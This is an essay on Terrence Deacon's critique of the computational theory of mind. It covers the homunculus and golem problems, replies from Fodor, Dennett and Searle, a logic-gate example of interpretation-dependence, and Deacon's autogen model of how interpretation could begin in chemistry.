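# Terrence Deacon's critique of the computational theory of mind and the homunculus problem

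## Homunculi and golems: two kinds of explanation that Deacon rejects

Terrence Deacon is a professor of biological anthropology and neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Incomplete Nature: How Mind Emerged from Matter* (2011), he asks how purposes, meanings and thoughts could have arisen in a physical world that once had none. He holds that existing theories tend to fail in one of two ways. Some explain the mind by an inner part that already has a mind's abilities, which he calls a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Others describe a mechanism without meaning, which he likens to a golem, the clay man of Jewish legend. He argues that computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, fails in both ways.

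Aboutness is the hardest property for these theories to explain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who reviewed Deacon's book unfavourably in the London Review of Books, gives the example of the words "George Washington slept here", which are about Washington. Only minds and the symbols they produce seem to have this property. A tree's shadow is not about the tree, and its rings indicate its age without being about it. Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a technical term that covers far more than intending to do something.

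On a computationalist account, a person who sees a dark sky and picks up an umbrella has done something like long division. The brain has symbols for clouds, rain and umbrellas, and it transforms these symbols by rules that depend only on their form. Much of the theory's appeal is that a machine can follow such rules.

Deacon's own word "ententional" covers more than aboutness. Logan (2012), in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon’s Incomplete Nature*, quotes his definition, which includes everything "intrinsically incomplete" in the sense of existing in relation to something outside itself. A shopping list qualifies, since it refers to food that is still in the shop. So does a heart, whose function sets a standard that a diseased heart fails to meet. Deacon also includes purposes, values and subjective experience. Whether all of these belong to one family is open to dispute. Fodor grants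 that a thought about Washington involves him only as something absent, but cannot see what consciousness is supposed to be the absence of.

### The signet ring and the regress

Deacon (2008), in *Shannon-Boltzmann-Darwin*, sets out the problem with an old example. Somebody presses a signet ring into warm wax. To a person who knows the custom, the mark represents the ring, its bearer and the bearer's office. Physically it is a dent, left when one object altered another, as a boot alters mud. It would be natural to say that the mark represents the ring because the two shapes correspond, but a bootprint corresponds to a boot just as well, and Deacon thinks correspondence alone cannot separate signs from other physical effects. The wax needs an interpreter, and from there the trouble grows:

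1. Nothing in the shape or chemistry of the wax settles what it is about.
2. The wax is a sign of the ring's bearer because somebody interprets it that way.
3. To interpret it, that person forms a thought about the bearer. The thought is a second sign, inside the head.
4. The brain activity that carries the thought is a physical state too, so the question about the wax returns: what makes this activity about the bearer?
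5. If the answer is that some part of the brain interprets the activity, that part must form an inner sign of its own, and step 3 begins again.

The series of inner readers either never ends or ends with one whose understanding nobody has explained. Deacon writes that the interpreting mind is "just what we hope to explain". Chaney (2016), in *Hidden Behind Homunculi*, found the same difficulty in the Pixar film *Inside Out*, where five characters, each an emotion, run an eleven-year-old girl from a control panel in her head. One of them, Joy, has a body and a range of feelings herself, which raises the question of whether she also has five characters and a control panel in her head.

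The argument depends on the assumption in step 2 that a sign gets its content from an interpreter. Deacon keeps this assumption and looks for an interpreter simple enough for chemistry to produce. Fodor would rather drop the assumption. He suggests that a thought may be about rain because of its causal connections with rain, which would answer step 4 without an interpreter.

That reply doesn't adequately explain error. A horse seen at dusk can cause the thought "cow", which is false even though the causal link is intact. Deacon considers error a standing problem for theories that base reference on correspondence or mapping, and a causal theory has the same problem. Fodor worked on it for years in other writings but didn't find a solution that philosophers generally accept.

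### Where Deacon finds homunculi

A homunculus explanation, as Deacon defines it (p. 47), appears to be a mechanistic account of life or mind but "only appeals to another cryptically equivalent process at some lower level". Segall quotes this passage in *Deacon’s Incomplete Nature (con’t.)* and goes through Deacon's examples. The oldest is a literal homunculus: early naturalists pictured a tiny, fully formed human being inside the sperm cell, which only had to grow. This assumed the bodily form it was supposed to explain. Biologists abandoned the idea long ago, but Deacon thinks many of them still reason the same way.

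Deacon's biological example is DNA. Treating the genome as a blueprint for the body brings back the preformed embryo, this time in code. Deacon argues instead (p. 69) that most of the information about an animal's structure arises afresh in each individual. Cells in different positions switch on different genes. Those genes change the shape of the embryo, the new shape changes the cells' surroundings, and the new surroundings affect which genes come on next. As Segall points out, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the biologist Richard Lewontin had already made much the same criticism, and Thompson denied that DNA is a programmer even in single-celled organisms. The criticism is sound, but it applies only to a metaphor, and a molecular biologist can accept all of it because every step in the cycle is ordinary mechanism.

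This kind of criticism is easy to take too far. Chaney wrote that natural selection also hides a homunculus, a tiny creature that pulls a lever marked "survive". A reader objected that the theory involves no striving, only differences between organisms, some of which help them survive and reproduce. Chaney conceded that he had overstated the point and that the sentence about striving was his own rhetoric, not a paraphrase of Deacon.

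The important case for computationalism is the "language of thought". Fodor proposed that people think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar, and the psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the idea. On this view, understanding the English sentence "it is raining" roughly means producing the matching sentence in the code. Deacon objects that this only relocates the problem, because the theory must still explain what it is to understand the inner sentence. He makes a similar criticism of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who credits speakers with an innate system of grammatical rules. Deacon calls putting the rules in the speaker's mind "a homuncular move that mistakes a map for the territory", because the linguist describes regularities in speech and then treats the description as their cause.

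The passage on Chomsky puzzled frank (2020), the organiser of an online reading group, who pointed out in the forum thread *Incomplete Nature* that Chomsky takes the rules to be part of the brain, and asked where else they could be. The objection seems fair. If neuroscientists found circuits that carry out the rules, the linguist's description would correspond to something in the brain. Until they do, the rules are a legitimate hypothesis about the brain.

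Fodor's inner code also has a good, if partial, defence, because nobody has to read it. A pocket calculator's circuits add by responding to the physical form of the digits, with no reader inside, and the brain might handle its own symbols in the same way. This removes the need for a homunculus to operate the symbols but doesn't explain what gives them their meaning, and Fodor grants Deacon that computation alone does not give them meaning.

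### Black boxes and starting points

Deacon accepts that a researcher may put a black box where a mechanism ought to be, provided that everyone agrees the mechanism still has to be explained. Gregor Mendel's hereditary "factors" are a good example, though not one of Deacon's. Mendel inferred them from ratios among pea plants, and biologists took decades to discover what they were made of. Deacon objects to black boxes that nobody may ever open. He says that Intelligent Design, the doctrine that a designer made living things, posits "a permanently unopenable black box" (p. 62), and he regards it as an attack on the logic and ethic of science.

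Deacon is nearly as critical of thinkers who share his dislike of reductionism. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead built experience into the basic events of nature. Deacon admires the attempt but thinks it doesn't explain why life and mind seem so different from inanimate matter. He also complains that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described organisms as systems that produce themselves, took that self-producing dynamic "for granted" (p. 6).

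Segall, who sides with Whitehead, rightly answers that Deacon also has an axiom, that matter is wholly without experience. The homunculus charge works best against a theory that is meant to derive mind from something else but covertly assumes it. Whitehead did not set out to derive mind, so to fault him Deacon must also claim that a good theory would try to.

### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that inner agents were harmless as long as each was stupider than whatever it helped to explain. If a theory says that the eyes deliver a picture to an inner viewer, a theorist can replace the viewer with a team of simpler agents, some of which detect only lines and others only colours, and then replace each of those with a team of even simpler ones. Eventually an agent only has to report whether a spot is white, which a simple machine can do.

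This breaks the regress at step 5, which tacitly assumes that the inner interpreter has the same ability as the whole person. If each agent can do strictly less than the one above it, the series must end after finitely many steps. The agents also satisfy Deacon's rule about black boxes, since each is a label for work that the theorist commits to breaking down further. A part can also share a property with the whole without making the explanation empty. For example, a bar magnet pulls because microscopic magnets inside it are lined up, and this explains why hammering the bar weakens it.

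Dennett's reply succeeds as an account of abilities but does less to explain aboutness. The agent at the bottom has two states, and an observer calls one of them "white". Dividing the task into smaller pieces does not explain why that state is about a white spot rather than about the voltage on the agent's input wire, or about nothing. Dennett answered that this asks for too much. In his view, having beliefs is roughly being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a believer. For anyone who accepts this, no regress remains. The novelist and blogger R. Scott Bakker loved Deacon's book but complained that it never engages with this family of views, which he considered its main opponent.

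Dennett later changed his mind about the bottom of the hierarchy, in good part because of Deacon. In his review of *Incomplete Nature*, he distinguished an "Enlightenment" camp in science, in which he put Darwin, Turing and himself, from a "Romantic" one that resists reduction. He wrote that Deacon's book had moved him some way towards the Romantics and that he was "re-examining fundamental working assumptions". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he regretted the old scheme and no longer thought that neurons work like the parts of a computer. A neuron is a living cell with a metabolism and a life cycle, and Deacon and others had persuaded him that this affects what it does. Neurons may have something like needs of their own, and human thought may depend on them.

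This was a real revision, but Dennett still called the brain "a kind of computer" and allowed that a simulation might be conscious if it reproduced every quirk of every neuron. Bakker thought Dennett meant even the neurons' "aims" in his usual sense, only as patterns worth tracking. In any case, Deacon would still need to explain a neuron's needs. Cells consist of molecules, and a theory that took a cell's needs as basic would still contain a homunculus, at the level of the cell.

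### Golems

Apprich's *Introduction* recounts the best-known version of the legend, in which Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a giant from the clay of the Vltava and writes *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. The giant comes to life and protects the city's Jews from attack. When the danger is over, the rabbi removes the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". Although it seems medieval, this version took full shape only in the twentieth century, according to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*.

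Deacon uses the golem to describe a body that behaves like a person when "nobody's home". According to a review in Skeptic magazine, he compares the human beings described by a science that ignored ententional phenomena to golems, or to the zombies of science fiction. They would go through the motions of kindness, and their pleasures and pains would have no value. A member of frank's reading group read the golem chapter as an attack on both preformationist and eliminativist theories, and especially on computational theories of mind.

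Eliminativism is the view that beliefs, purposes and meanings do not exist as people ordinarily conceive them, and that science should drop them. Few scientists say they hold this view. In *Teleology for the Perplexed*, Sherman and Deacon describe a more common habit in the sciences of treating purposes as by-products that may exist but have no physical effects.

A golem explanation isn't wrong just because it makes life sound bleak. Deacon has a better objection in a remark by Fodor, which frank found in the book's first chapter. Fodor says that if a person's wanting something is not literally a cause of reaching for it, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". This shows how much an eliminativist has to give up, but it doesn't refute eliminativism, since people have been wrong about a great deal before. In the next chapter, Deacon includes Fodor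 among those whose explanations rely on a homunculus.

The strongest argument is that a theory cannot explain how living and thinking things differ from rocks and weather by merely eliminating purposes. In a passage that Logan quotes, Deacon calls this difference "an essential fact to be explained, not explained away" (p. 140). Mechanistic language also tends to reintroduce purposes unnoticed. According to Segall, Deacon finds (pp. 52–53) that neuroscientists who think of themselves as reductionists still frame their theories in homuncular terms. "The cortex decides which signals to ignore" is a sentence of this type because it attributes a person's action to a part of the brain.

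An eliminativist can accept the demand for an explanation and try to meet it, as Bakker does in *Incomplete Cognition*, his eliminativist reading of Deacon's book. He starts by agreeing with Deacon that people explain what they do by goals, rules and desires, but find "only absence and perplexity" when they try to explain those in turn. Deacon takes this absence to be a feature of the world that physics has to make room for, while Bakker, as his title suggests, places it in human cognition.

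His reason appears in a passage that *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013) quotes from another of his essays. The brain has almost no access to its own machinery, so when it monitors its own thinking it misses the neural causes and represents thought in "nonmechanical, acausal, magical terms". On this view, judgements about right and wrong, and aboutness too, are mistakes the brain makes about itself. If so, Deacon is trying to give a physical explanation of something that is an illusion.

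*Unnecessary Mechanism* answers Bakker with Whitehead's gibe about scientists whose purpose is to prove that they have no purposes. Eliminativists had already faced this kind of objection, and Paul Churchland answered it in 1981 with a parody in which a believer in vital spirit tells a sceptic that, if there were no such thing, the sceptic would be dead and the denial meaningless. The parody works because Whitehead's gibe and the vitalist's argument both assume what is in dispute.

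A better objection concerns Bakker's claim that the brain "mischaracterizes" its activity. A state can get something wrong only if it is about that thing, and Bakker's theory was supposed to do without aboutness. He can try to restate the claim in purely causal terms by saying that certain pathways are missing, so the brain's reports about itself vary with only a few coarse features of what its neurons are doing. But a device with limited inputs isn't necessarily making a mistake, and without a mistake there is no illusion for his theory to expose. Bakker needs to explain what makes one brain state wrong and another right without relying on aboutness. Deacon, who wants to explain error rather than abolish it, needs such an explanation just as much.

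## The computer: why Deacon says that computation is not about anything

A pocket calculator can add without a reader inside it, but Deacon argues that without people outside it who take its displays for numbers, there would be no adding, only electrical changes. He made this argument well before *Incomplete Nature*. In a passage of *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that *Symbolic Consciousness* (2022) quotes, he complains that people call typed characters "symbols" as if the characters referred to things by themselves, and call the switching of signals a "computation" because it resembles what a person does to work out a sum. In his view, "All the representational properties are vested in the interpreter."

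The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer is a physical mechanism. Each of its states follows from earlier ones by ordinary physical causes.
2. Those states count as symbols, and the changes between them as computation, only under an interpretation, which is a rule that pairs physical states with numbers, words or other things.
3. The mechanism does not supply the interpretation. The people who design, program and use it do.
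4. Therefore, whatever meaning the computer's states have is borrowed from those people.

Philosophers usually call such meaning "derived". *Jochen's Intentional Automata* (2016) gives the examples of books, words and pictures, which mean something because an author or an audience takes them to. Deacon puts software in the same class, describing computers as "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves" (p. 100). The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles quotes this line to dispute it in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019).

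One more step turns this into an argument against computationalism. A person's thoughts cannot all get their meaning from someone else's thoughts, because those thoughts would need to get their meaning from somewhere too, and the regress of interpreters would start again. If thoughts have meaning of their own and computations do not, there must be more to thinking than computation. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, so the argument depends on the other two premises.

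### One circuit, two functions

A standard illustration of premise 2, which is not Deacon's own, uses a simple circuit with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. Under the usual convention, as Hayles describes it, five volts count as 1 and zero volts as 0. With high as 1, the circuit has this table:

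| Input voltages | Output voltage | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low, high | low | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| high, low | low | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| high, high | high | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only when A and B are both 1, so the circuit computes AND. But an engineer could just as well read low as 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
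| low, low | low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| low, high | low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| high, low | low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| high, high | high | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes OR. Both conventions fit every measurement, however precise, so the physics of the circuit alone does not determine which of the two functions it computes. Even if something did settle this, the 1s would still not be about anything. A 1 could stand for a true sentence, a closed door or a vote in favour, and the table would look the same.

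The engineer can read the circuit as computing only some functions, so the example does not show that a circuit computes whatever anyone likes. If the engineer may choose a separate convention for each of the three wires, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to read the circuit, and each gives a different function. But there are sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, so no choice of conventions gives the other eight. One of those eight is "exclusive or", whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Its table has two 1s and two 0s in the output column, whereas the circuit produces one voltage in three rows and the other voltage in the fourth. Relabelling the wires can reorder the rows or swap the output digits, but it cannot turn a three-to-one split into an even one.

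Premise 2 is therefore true in a moderate form, in which the function depends partly on the interpretation and partly on the circuit. In a sentence that Logan quotes, Deacon makes the stronger claim that computation is "in the mind of the beholder" (p. 525) and is not part of what physically happens. The eight unreachable functions show that this claim is too strong.

### What Deacon adds to Searle

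The philosopher John Searle argued for premise 2 before Deacon did. His best-known argument, the Chinese Room of 1980, imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for handling Chinese characters to give sensible answers to questions in Chinese. The person carries out the program without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concluded that a program's formal rules are not enough for meaning.

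A decade later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle decided that he had conceded too much by assuming that a computer really does manipulate formal symbols. He now argued that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He compared being a 0, or a step in a program, to being a chair. Explorers might find a chair-shaped rock, but it functions as a chair only for somebody who uses it as one.

Searle's most notorious example is the wall behind his back. So many molecules move in it that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. On the textbook definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar. Searle thought that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. But he didn't think this would help computationalism much, because a physical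 state would still count as computational only because somebody had assigned it a computational role.

Searle used this point against Dennett's teams of ever stupider agents. A machine might multiply six by eight through repeated addition, and add by operating on binary digits, until at the bottom level it only exchanges 0s and 1s. But calling a voltage a 0 already interprets it, so the bottom level needs someone to interpret it as much as the top does. The AND/OR circuit supports his argument, since it belongs at the bottom level and still has two interpretations. Whoever buys a computer can interpret what it does, but Searle asks of the brain, "And who is the user?"

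Anyone whom Searle has convinced will find little new in Deacon's premises. Searle takes it as given that people can interpret things and regards this as a biological ability. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism*, complains that Searle never identifies the powers of the brain that are responsible, at least for consciousness, and leaves the matter to neuroscience. Deacon's contribution is to ask what an interpreter is. He tries to say what kind of physical organisation it must have, and why computers lack it.

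### Heat, noise and constraints

His physical argument comes from the chapter of *Incomplete Nature* called "Sentience", which *Organisms vs Machines* (2022) quotes at length. It starts from the fact that the molecules in any warm object jostle one another at random. A computer works only if this jostling does not blur the difference between the states that count as 0 and those that count as 1, so engineers use rigid parts, a steady power supply and many thresholds. Hayles, making a different point, gives the example of a five-volt signal that sags to 4.7 volts, which the electronics treat as high and restore to five. Such precautions let programmers ignore the heat and noise in the machine.

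Deacon explains this in terms of constraint, his word for a restriction on what a system could otherwise do. In an interview with Nick Jikomes, he says that a machine works because its parts can move in some ways and not others. If someone loosens a few bolts, the parts can move in more ways and the machine stops working. The machine's builders imposed these constraints for the sake of what it produces, not to keep it in existence.

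An organism has soft, irregular parts that it constantly replaces as they break down. It uses the energy flowing through it to generate the constraints that hold it together, so disorderly molecular motion, which an engineer tries to shut out, helps keep it orderly. Deacon tells Jikomes that an organism's design is internal and that the organism's purpose is to maintain that design. When it dies, the constraints lapse, and the chemical reactions they had prevented break down the body. Deacon concludes that computation only "transfers extrinsically imposed constraints from substrate to substrate" (p. 498), while cognition generates its own constraints.

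The contrast is less sharp than Deacon makes it sound, because living things suppress noise too. A nerve impulse is all or nothing, so a neuron has a threshold much as a transistor does, and enzymes proofread DNA while a cell copies it. The remaining difference is that a cell makes its own proofreading enzymes from food, whereas a chip neither makes nor repairs its transistors.

Deacon applies the argument to "machine code, neural nets, or symbol processing" alike. Neural networks, including the ones in today's language models, look like the hardest case for him because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs are good enough, so it is misleading to say that designers impose each constraint. But the constraints that training produces do nothing to preserve the chip that runs the network. The chip lasts just as long if the network mislabels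 every photograph it receives. Logan quotes Deacon as saying that computations are insentient because they are "not teleodynamic in their organization" (p. 536), which means roughly that they do not maintain the conditions for their own existence.

This real physical difference supports premise 3 only if a system must maintain itself to interpret anything. Hayles denies that it must. She agrees with Deacon that brains do not work like computers and that computers are not autonomous. But she thinks he wrongly extends a requirement for living things to machines, and that machines can make meanings in partnership with people. She singles out his remark that a finished computation produces nothing except a "physical rearrangement of matter and energy" (p. 525). She estimates that everyone on Earth would have to work full time to match what computers do.

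That shows how useful computers are, which Deacon can accept, since cranes also do work that human muscles could not. Hayles also points out that computers can go wrong, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit. But the flipped bit is an error only relative to what the designers wanted it to do, and physically it is just another voltage change. Hayles herself says that people could build signs into computers only because signs had already evolved in humans. She disagrees with Deacon mainly about how much it matters that the meaning in computers comes from people.

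### Fodor's robot

Fodor grants that computations alone are not about anything. In his London Review of Books review, he extends his suggestion about causal connections to include machines. A computer can't think about the weather, but perhaps a robot could, with a computer inside it and the right connections with its surroundings. This is an objection to premise 3, because a mechanism with sensors and limbs might supply its own interpretation.

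The AND/OR circuit shows why the idea is attractive. Some factory presses have two buttons, placed so that the operator must use both hands and cannot leave one under the press. Suppose each button sends a high voltage while it is down, and the press closes when the circuit's output is high. If high is 1, the circuit computes AND, meaning that the press closes when the left and right buttons are down. If low is 1, it computes OR, meaning that the press stays open when the left or right button is up. Once the wires lead to real buttons and a real press, both readings state the same rule, so nobody has to choose between them.

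However, the wiring does not fully determine what the voltage is about. Suppose an operator tapes one button down and leaves a hand under the press. The voltage on that wire is high, which is correct if it is about the button but false if it is about the operator's hand. We could decide by asking what the designers wanted the wire to indicate, but then the meaning is borrowed again. Fodor needs a way to decide that does not rely on anybody's intentions. This is the same problem of error that causal theories already had with the horse and the cow.

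One of Deacon's answers is weak because it repeats the assumption that Fodor wants to drop. In a passage that Logan quotes (p. 392), Deacon writes that almost any physical difference could inform somebody about the things it is causally linked to, but that the great majority of these differences are not interpreted and so are not information about anything.

Deacon gives a better answer in a text for a 2015 workshop, which the website Information Philosopher quotes. Guidance systems and adaptive algorithms pursue goals in the limited sense that they reduce the deviation from some target state. For interpretation, Deacon also requires that reaching the goal help maintain the system that is disposed to pursue it. A homing missile has strong causal ties to the aircraft it follows and corrects its own course, but it fails this test because it is destroyed when it succeeds.

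The extra condition gives Deacon a standard of error that does not come from a designer. He tells Jikomes that physics contains no good or bad processes, but that for a living thing there can be "good chemistry and bad chemistry", depending on whether the chemistry supports that living thing. If a state of the system leads it to damage itself, something has gone wrong by the system's own standard. Causal ties alone provide no such standard, so Deacon's account is stronger than Fodor's on this point.

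But the condition does not exclude robots. A robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already reaches a goal that keeps it running, although it cannot repair its motor or make new parts. A robot that could also do those things might meet Deacon's condition. He could then accept an amended version of Fodor's suggestion, that the robot might think about the weather if its responses to the weather helped keep it in existence.

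### Whether computationalism needs meaningful symbols

Miłkowski defends a form of computationalism that concedes much of this. He claims that the brain is an information-processing mechanism and that information processing is necessary for cognition, but not that it is sufficient. On his view, a computer's symbols need not mean anything, and even a single AND gate is a computer, although it runs no program. If Searle is right that computers have no meaning in them, the brain may still be a computer whose meaning comes from something else. Miłkowski notes that most theorists already explain meaning by something other than computation, often biological function.

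The borrowed-meaning argument is therefore a problem for only some computationalists. Searle uses "Strong AI" for the view that having a mind is nothing more than having the right program. On that view computation must carry meaning by itself, and it can't if premises 2 and 3 are true. Fodor's view is more modest, because it explains meaning by causal relations with the world. Deacon doesn't make this distinction when he describes the computational theory as a mapping of "specific extrinsic properties or meanings" onto machine states (p. 495), which makes borrowed meaning part of the theory by definition.

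Computation and meaning may not be separable in the way Miłkowski wants. According to Maley (2023), the orthodox account of computation depends on an account of representation, and nobody has a complete account of representation. If the orthodox account is right, brain states without meaning would not be computational states. Maley mentions the alternative of characterising computation without representation, but Miłkowski would then need some other reason to say that the brain computes and Searle's wall does not.

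His reason is that a computational model, like any other mathematical model in science, describes causal connections in a physical system and can be false. If computation depended only on the observer, he asks, why would anyone buy a new computer instead of ascribing new software to the old one? This is a good reply to the example of the wall, and the "exclusive or" reading of the circuit shows how a computational description can be plainly false. But Miłkowski goes too far in calling his view the contemporary consensus. *Computation in Context* (2024) lists seven kinds of restriction that philosophers have proposed to exclude cases like the wall, and finds that none has clearly won.

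Even so, the choice between AND and OR remains open, but Miłkowski can treat it as harmless. Physicists could have called the electron's charge positive without making electricity a matter of opinion.

He is less convincing on the objection that people are organisms and computers are not. He calls it true but irrelevant, since engineers can build a computer out of DNA. But Deacon's contrast concerns organisation, not material. Chemists who assemble a DNA computer to solve their own problem impose its constraints, just as the makers of a laptop do.

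A brain might maintain itself and generate its own constraints, and so have meanings of its own, while also processing information by rules. This possibility does count against Deacon, who contrasts what computation does with what cognition does as though a brain had to do one or the other.

The closest he comes to an answer is his view of how thoughts relate to neurons. According to Information Philosopher, he rejects a one-to-one correspondence between the two and thinks that mental events are probably statistical regularities across huge numbers of noisy neuronal events. If so, a list of what each neuron does would not reveal the symbols of a program. But the voltage on a wire is also an average over a vast number of electrons, and engineers compute with it, so a computationalist can look for the brain's symbols among the averages. To rule this out, Deacon would have to show that the way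 neurons keep themselves alive affects thought in ways that no computational description could capture, and the borrowed-meaning argument does not help him show that.

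## The autogen: Deacon's model of how interpretation could begin in chemistry

If every sign needs an interpreter, the first interpreter must have arisen from parts that did not interpret anything. Deacon looks for this first interpreter at the origin of life. He tells Jikomes that the first living process had no designer and came about by chance, so it must have been simple, and people should be able to understand it.

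Many biologists think life began with a molecule that copied itself, probably RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Deacon doesn't think copying can explain meaning, because a copy merely corresponds to its original, as a wax seal does to the signet ring (Deacon 2023, *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*). He proposes starting instead with the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that re-forms after damage. He considers it the simplest possible interpreter.

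### Constraints and three levels of dynamics

The autogen depends on constraints, which Deacon treats as a kind of absence. In Logan's example, the cylinder of a car engine lets the burning gas expand only against the piston. Deacon would say that the engine runs because of movements the gas does not make. He is interested in the constraint, which stays the same if a mechanic replaces the steel cylinder with an aluminium one, though one could also say that the engine runs because of the metal, which is present.

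Deacon distinguishes three levels of dynamics by what happens to constraints. At the lowest level, which he calls homeodynamic, they disappear. A hot spoon in cold water loses heat until both are at the same temperature, and the difference that could have driven an engine is gone.

At the morphodynamic level, constraints form spontaneously. When a cook heats a thin layer of oil from below, hot oil rises and cool oil sinks, and under the right conditions the currents form hexagonal cells. The molecules then move in fewer ways than before. The cells also carry heat upwards faster than still oil would, which helps level out the temperature difference that sustains them, and they vanish soon after the cook turns off the stove.

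At the teleodynamic level, a system preserves the constraints its own processes depend on. A bacterium, for example, uses energy to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that allow it to use energy. Deacon tells Jikomes that organisms need self-organising processes to create order, but cannot let those processes run to completion. He proposes combining two such processes, so that each provides the conditions the other needs and keeps it from running to completion.

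### How an autogen would work

One of the two processes is a set of reactions whose products speed each other up. The other is self-assembly, in which molecules fit together into a shell, as the proteins of many viruses do. Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon, in *Exploring Constraint*, describe a version with seven kinds of molecule, A to G:

1. A and B combine to form C. F is a catalyst for this reaction, meaning that it speeds the reaction up and survives it.
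2. D and E combine to form F and G, with C as the catalyst. More F leads to more C, and more C leads to more F, so both multiply until the raw materials run out.
3. G molecules stick together and form a shell. This works best where there are many of them, which is where the first two reactions are taking place.
4. The shell is therefore likely to close around some C and F. The reactions inside soon use up the raw materials trapped with them and stop. The raw materials outside remain, because the catalysts can no longer reach them.
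5. Eventually something breaks the shell, and C and F spill out. If there are raw materials nearby, the reactions start again and produce enough G for a new shell, or even for two.

The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart or exhausting their raw materials, and the catalysts make the new G that replaces a broken shell. After enough breakages every original molecule may be gone, but the catalysts and the shell material still occur together. Deacon regards this lasting constraint as a simple form of memory. Autogens that picked up other useful molecules could pass them on too, so he thinks autogens could evolve.

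A closed autogen does nothing until something outside breaks it. The cognitive scientist Tom Froese doubted that a system that merely reacts has any activity of its own. Deacon answers that seeds and spores also lie dormant until outside conditions activate them. In his view, the source of the constraints on a system's energy matters, not the source of the energy. His reply is reasonable, although a seed starts growing on stored energy and a simple autogen has none. The reply also sets a lower standard than his book, where he wrote that organisms, being teleodynamic, "do not merely react mechanically" to disturbances (p. 487).

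### The evidence so far

In 2023 Deacon still described autogens as undiscovered, and predicted that scientists would find them in sea water, in deep petroleum deposits or on other planets. He suggested screening for virus-like protein complexes that lack nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. He calls his account a "proof of principle" and does not specify which molecules would form an autogen. Catalysis and self-assembly are both common in living things, but no one has yet shown that one small set of molecules can combine them as an autogen requires.

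In a computer simulation published in 2016, Leijnen and colleagues scattered 1,000 particles, divided equally among types A, B, D and E, over a 10-by-10 grid. The particles moved at random and could react when they met in the same square. G particles formed clumps, which the researchers call crystals, that could take in C and F particles and release them when they broke. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without catalysts, in which the same number of G particles appeared at each step but in random squares.

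They measured constraint by how unevenly the G particles were spread:

H = −(1 / log₂ 100) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all G particles in square i. H is 1 when every square has the same share and 0 when all the particles are in one square, so a lower H means more constraint. After 1,000 steps, the researchers made the crystals more fragile and ran the simulation for another 4,000. The percentages below follow from their formula for breakage.

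| Chance per step that a ten-particle crystal loses a particle | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (unchanged) | G was more concentrated without the catalysts |
| 4% | G was more concentrated with the catalysts |
| 28% | Concentrations persisted with the catalysts and largely fell apart without them |
| 83% | Crystals fell apart even with the catalysts |

Linking the two processes therefore preserved constraint when the crystals were moderately fragile. The comparison does not show why, because the version without catalysts differed in two ways. Its G particles did not form close together, and its crystals had no catalysts to store. A second experiment suggests that storage mattered. The researchers gave each crystal a random capacity of one to five catalysts. Crystals with more capacity tended to grow larger, although capacity did not directly affect growth or breakage.

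However, the simulation assumed much of what a chemist would want to know. Its rules made crystals take in catalysts, so the results do not show that a real shell would close around the right molecules. Free C and F particles also had a 50% chance at each step of turning back into raw materials, so the reactions were unlikely to run out of those materials. The researchers left out heat and energy, which are central to Deacon's three levels, and did not test whether anything in the system was interpreting anything.

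### How new the idea is

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of a self-producing system in 1974. In it, a catalyst turns pairs of particles into links, which join into a boundary around the catalyst. The model makes it hard to accept Deacon's complaint that Varela and Maturana took self-production for granted.

Evan Thompson made a broader criticism in his review of *Incomplete Nature*. According to Segall's *Deacon’s Incomplete Nature (con’t.)*, Thompson thought Deacon exaggerated his differences from Varela and failed to cite books that had clearly influenced him, including Thompson's own *Mind in Life* (2007). Thompson was not a neutral judge, because he had known Varela since 1977 and had written a tribute to him, *Life and mind* (2004), which traced the links between Varela's biology and his work on conscious experience. But Segall also noticed that Deacon overlooked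 Varela's last decade of work, including a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber on natural purposes, the subject of Deacon's book.

When Froese raised a similar complaint, Deacon called it "a fair criticism" and admitted that he had never compared the theories systematically. He said he starts from particular molecular processes instead of abstract principles, and from a virus instead of a cell. The models also differ. An autogen makes its own catalysts, whereas the catalyst in the 1974 model is there from the start, and an autogen can lie inert for long periods. Still, Thompson seems to be right that the two theories are closely related.

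### Fodor on emergence

Deacon says that an autogen has properties, such as maintaining itself, that do not reduce to the chemical properties of its components. Fodor objects to this kind of claim in his London Review of Books review of Deacon's book. His example is an army, which can overrun a country when no single soldier can. The army is only the soldiers "taken together", and Fodor thinks it would be a sort of miracle if its powers didn't reduce to theirs. He admits to skipping a lot of the book and does not mention the autogen, but his objection applies to it.

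The simulation supports Fodor's view. Its rules cover only how particles move, react and break up, and the lasting concentrations of G followed from those rules. The molecules' positions clearly matter, since an autogen's molecules would probably never form a shell again if someone stirred them into a lake. But "taken together" can include positions. Deacon could give up the stronger claim and keep the autogen model, because an autogen would re-form after damage even if its behaviour reduced entirely to molecules and their arrangement.

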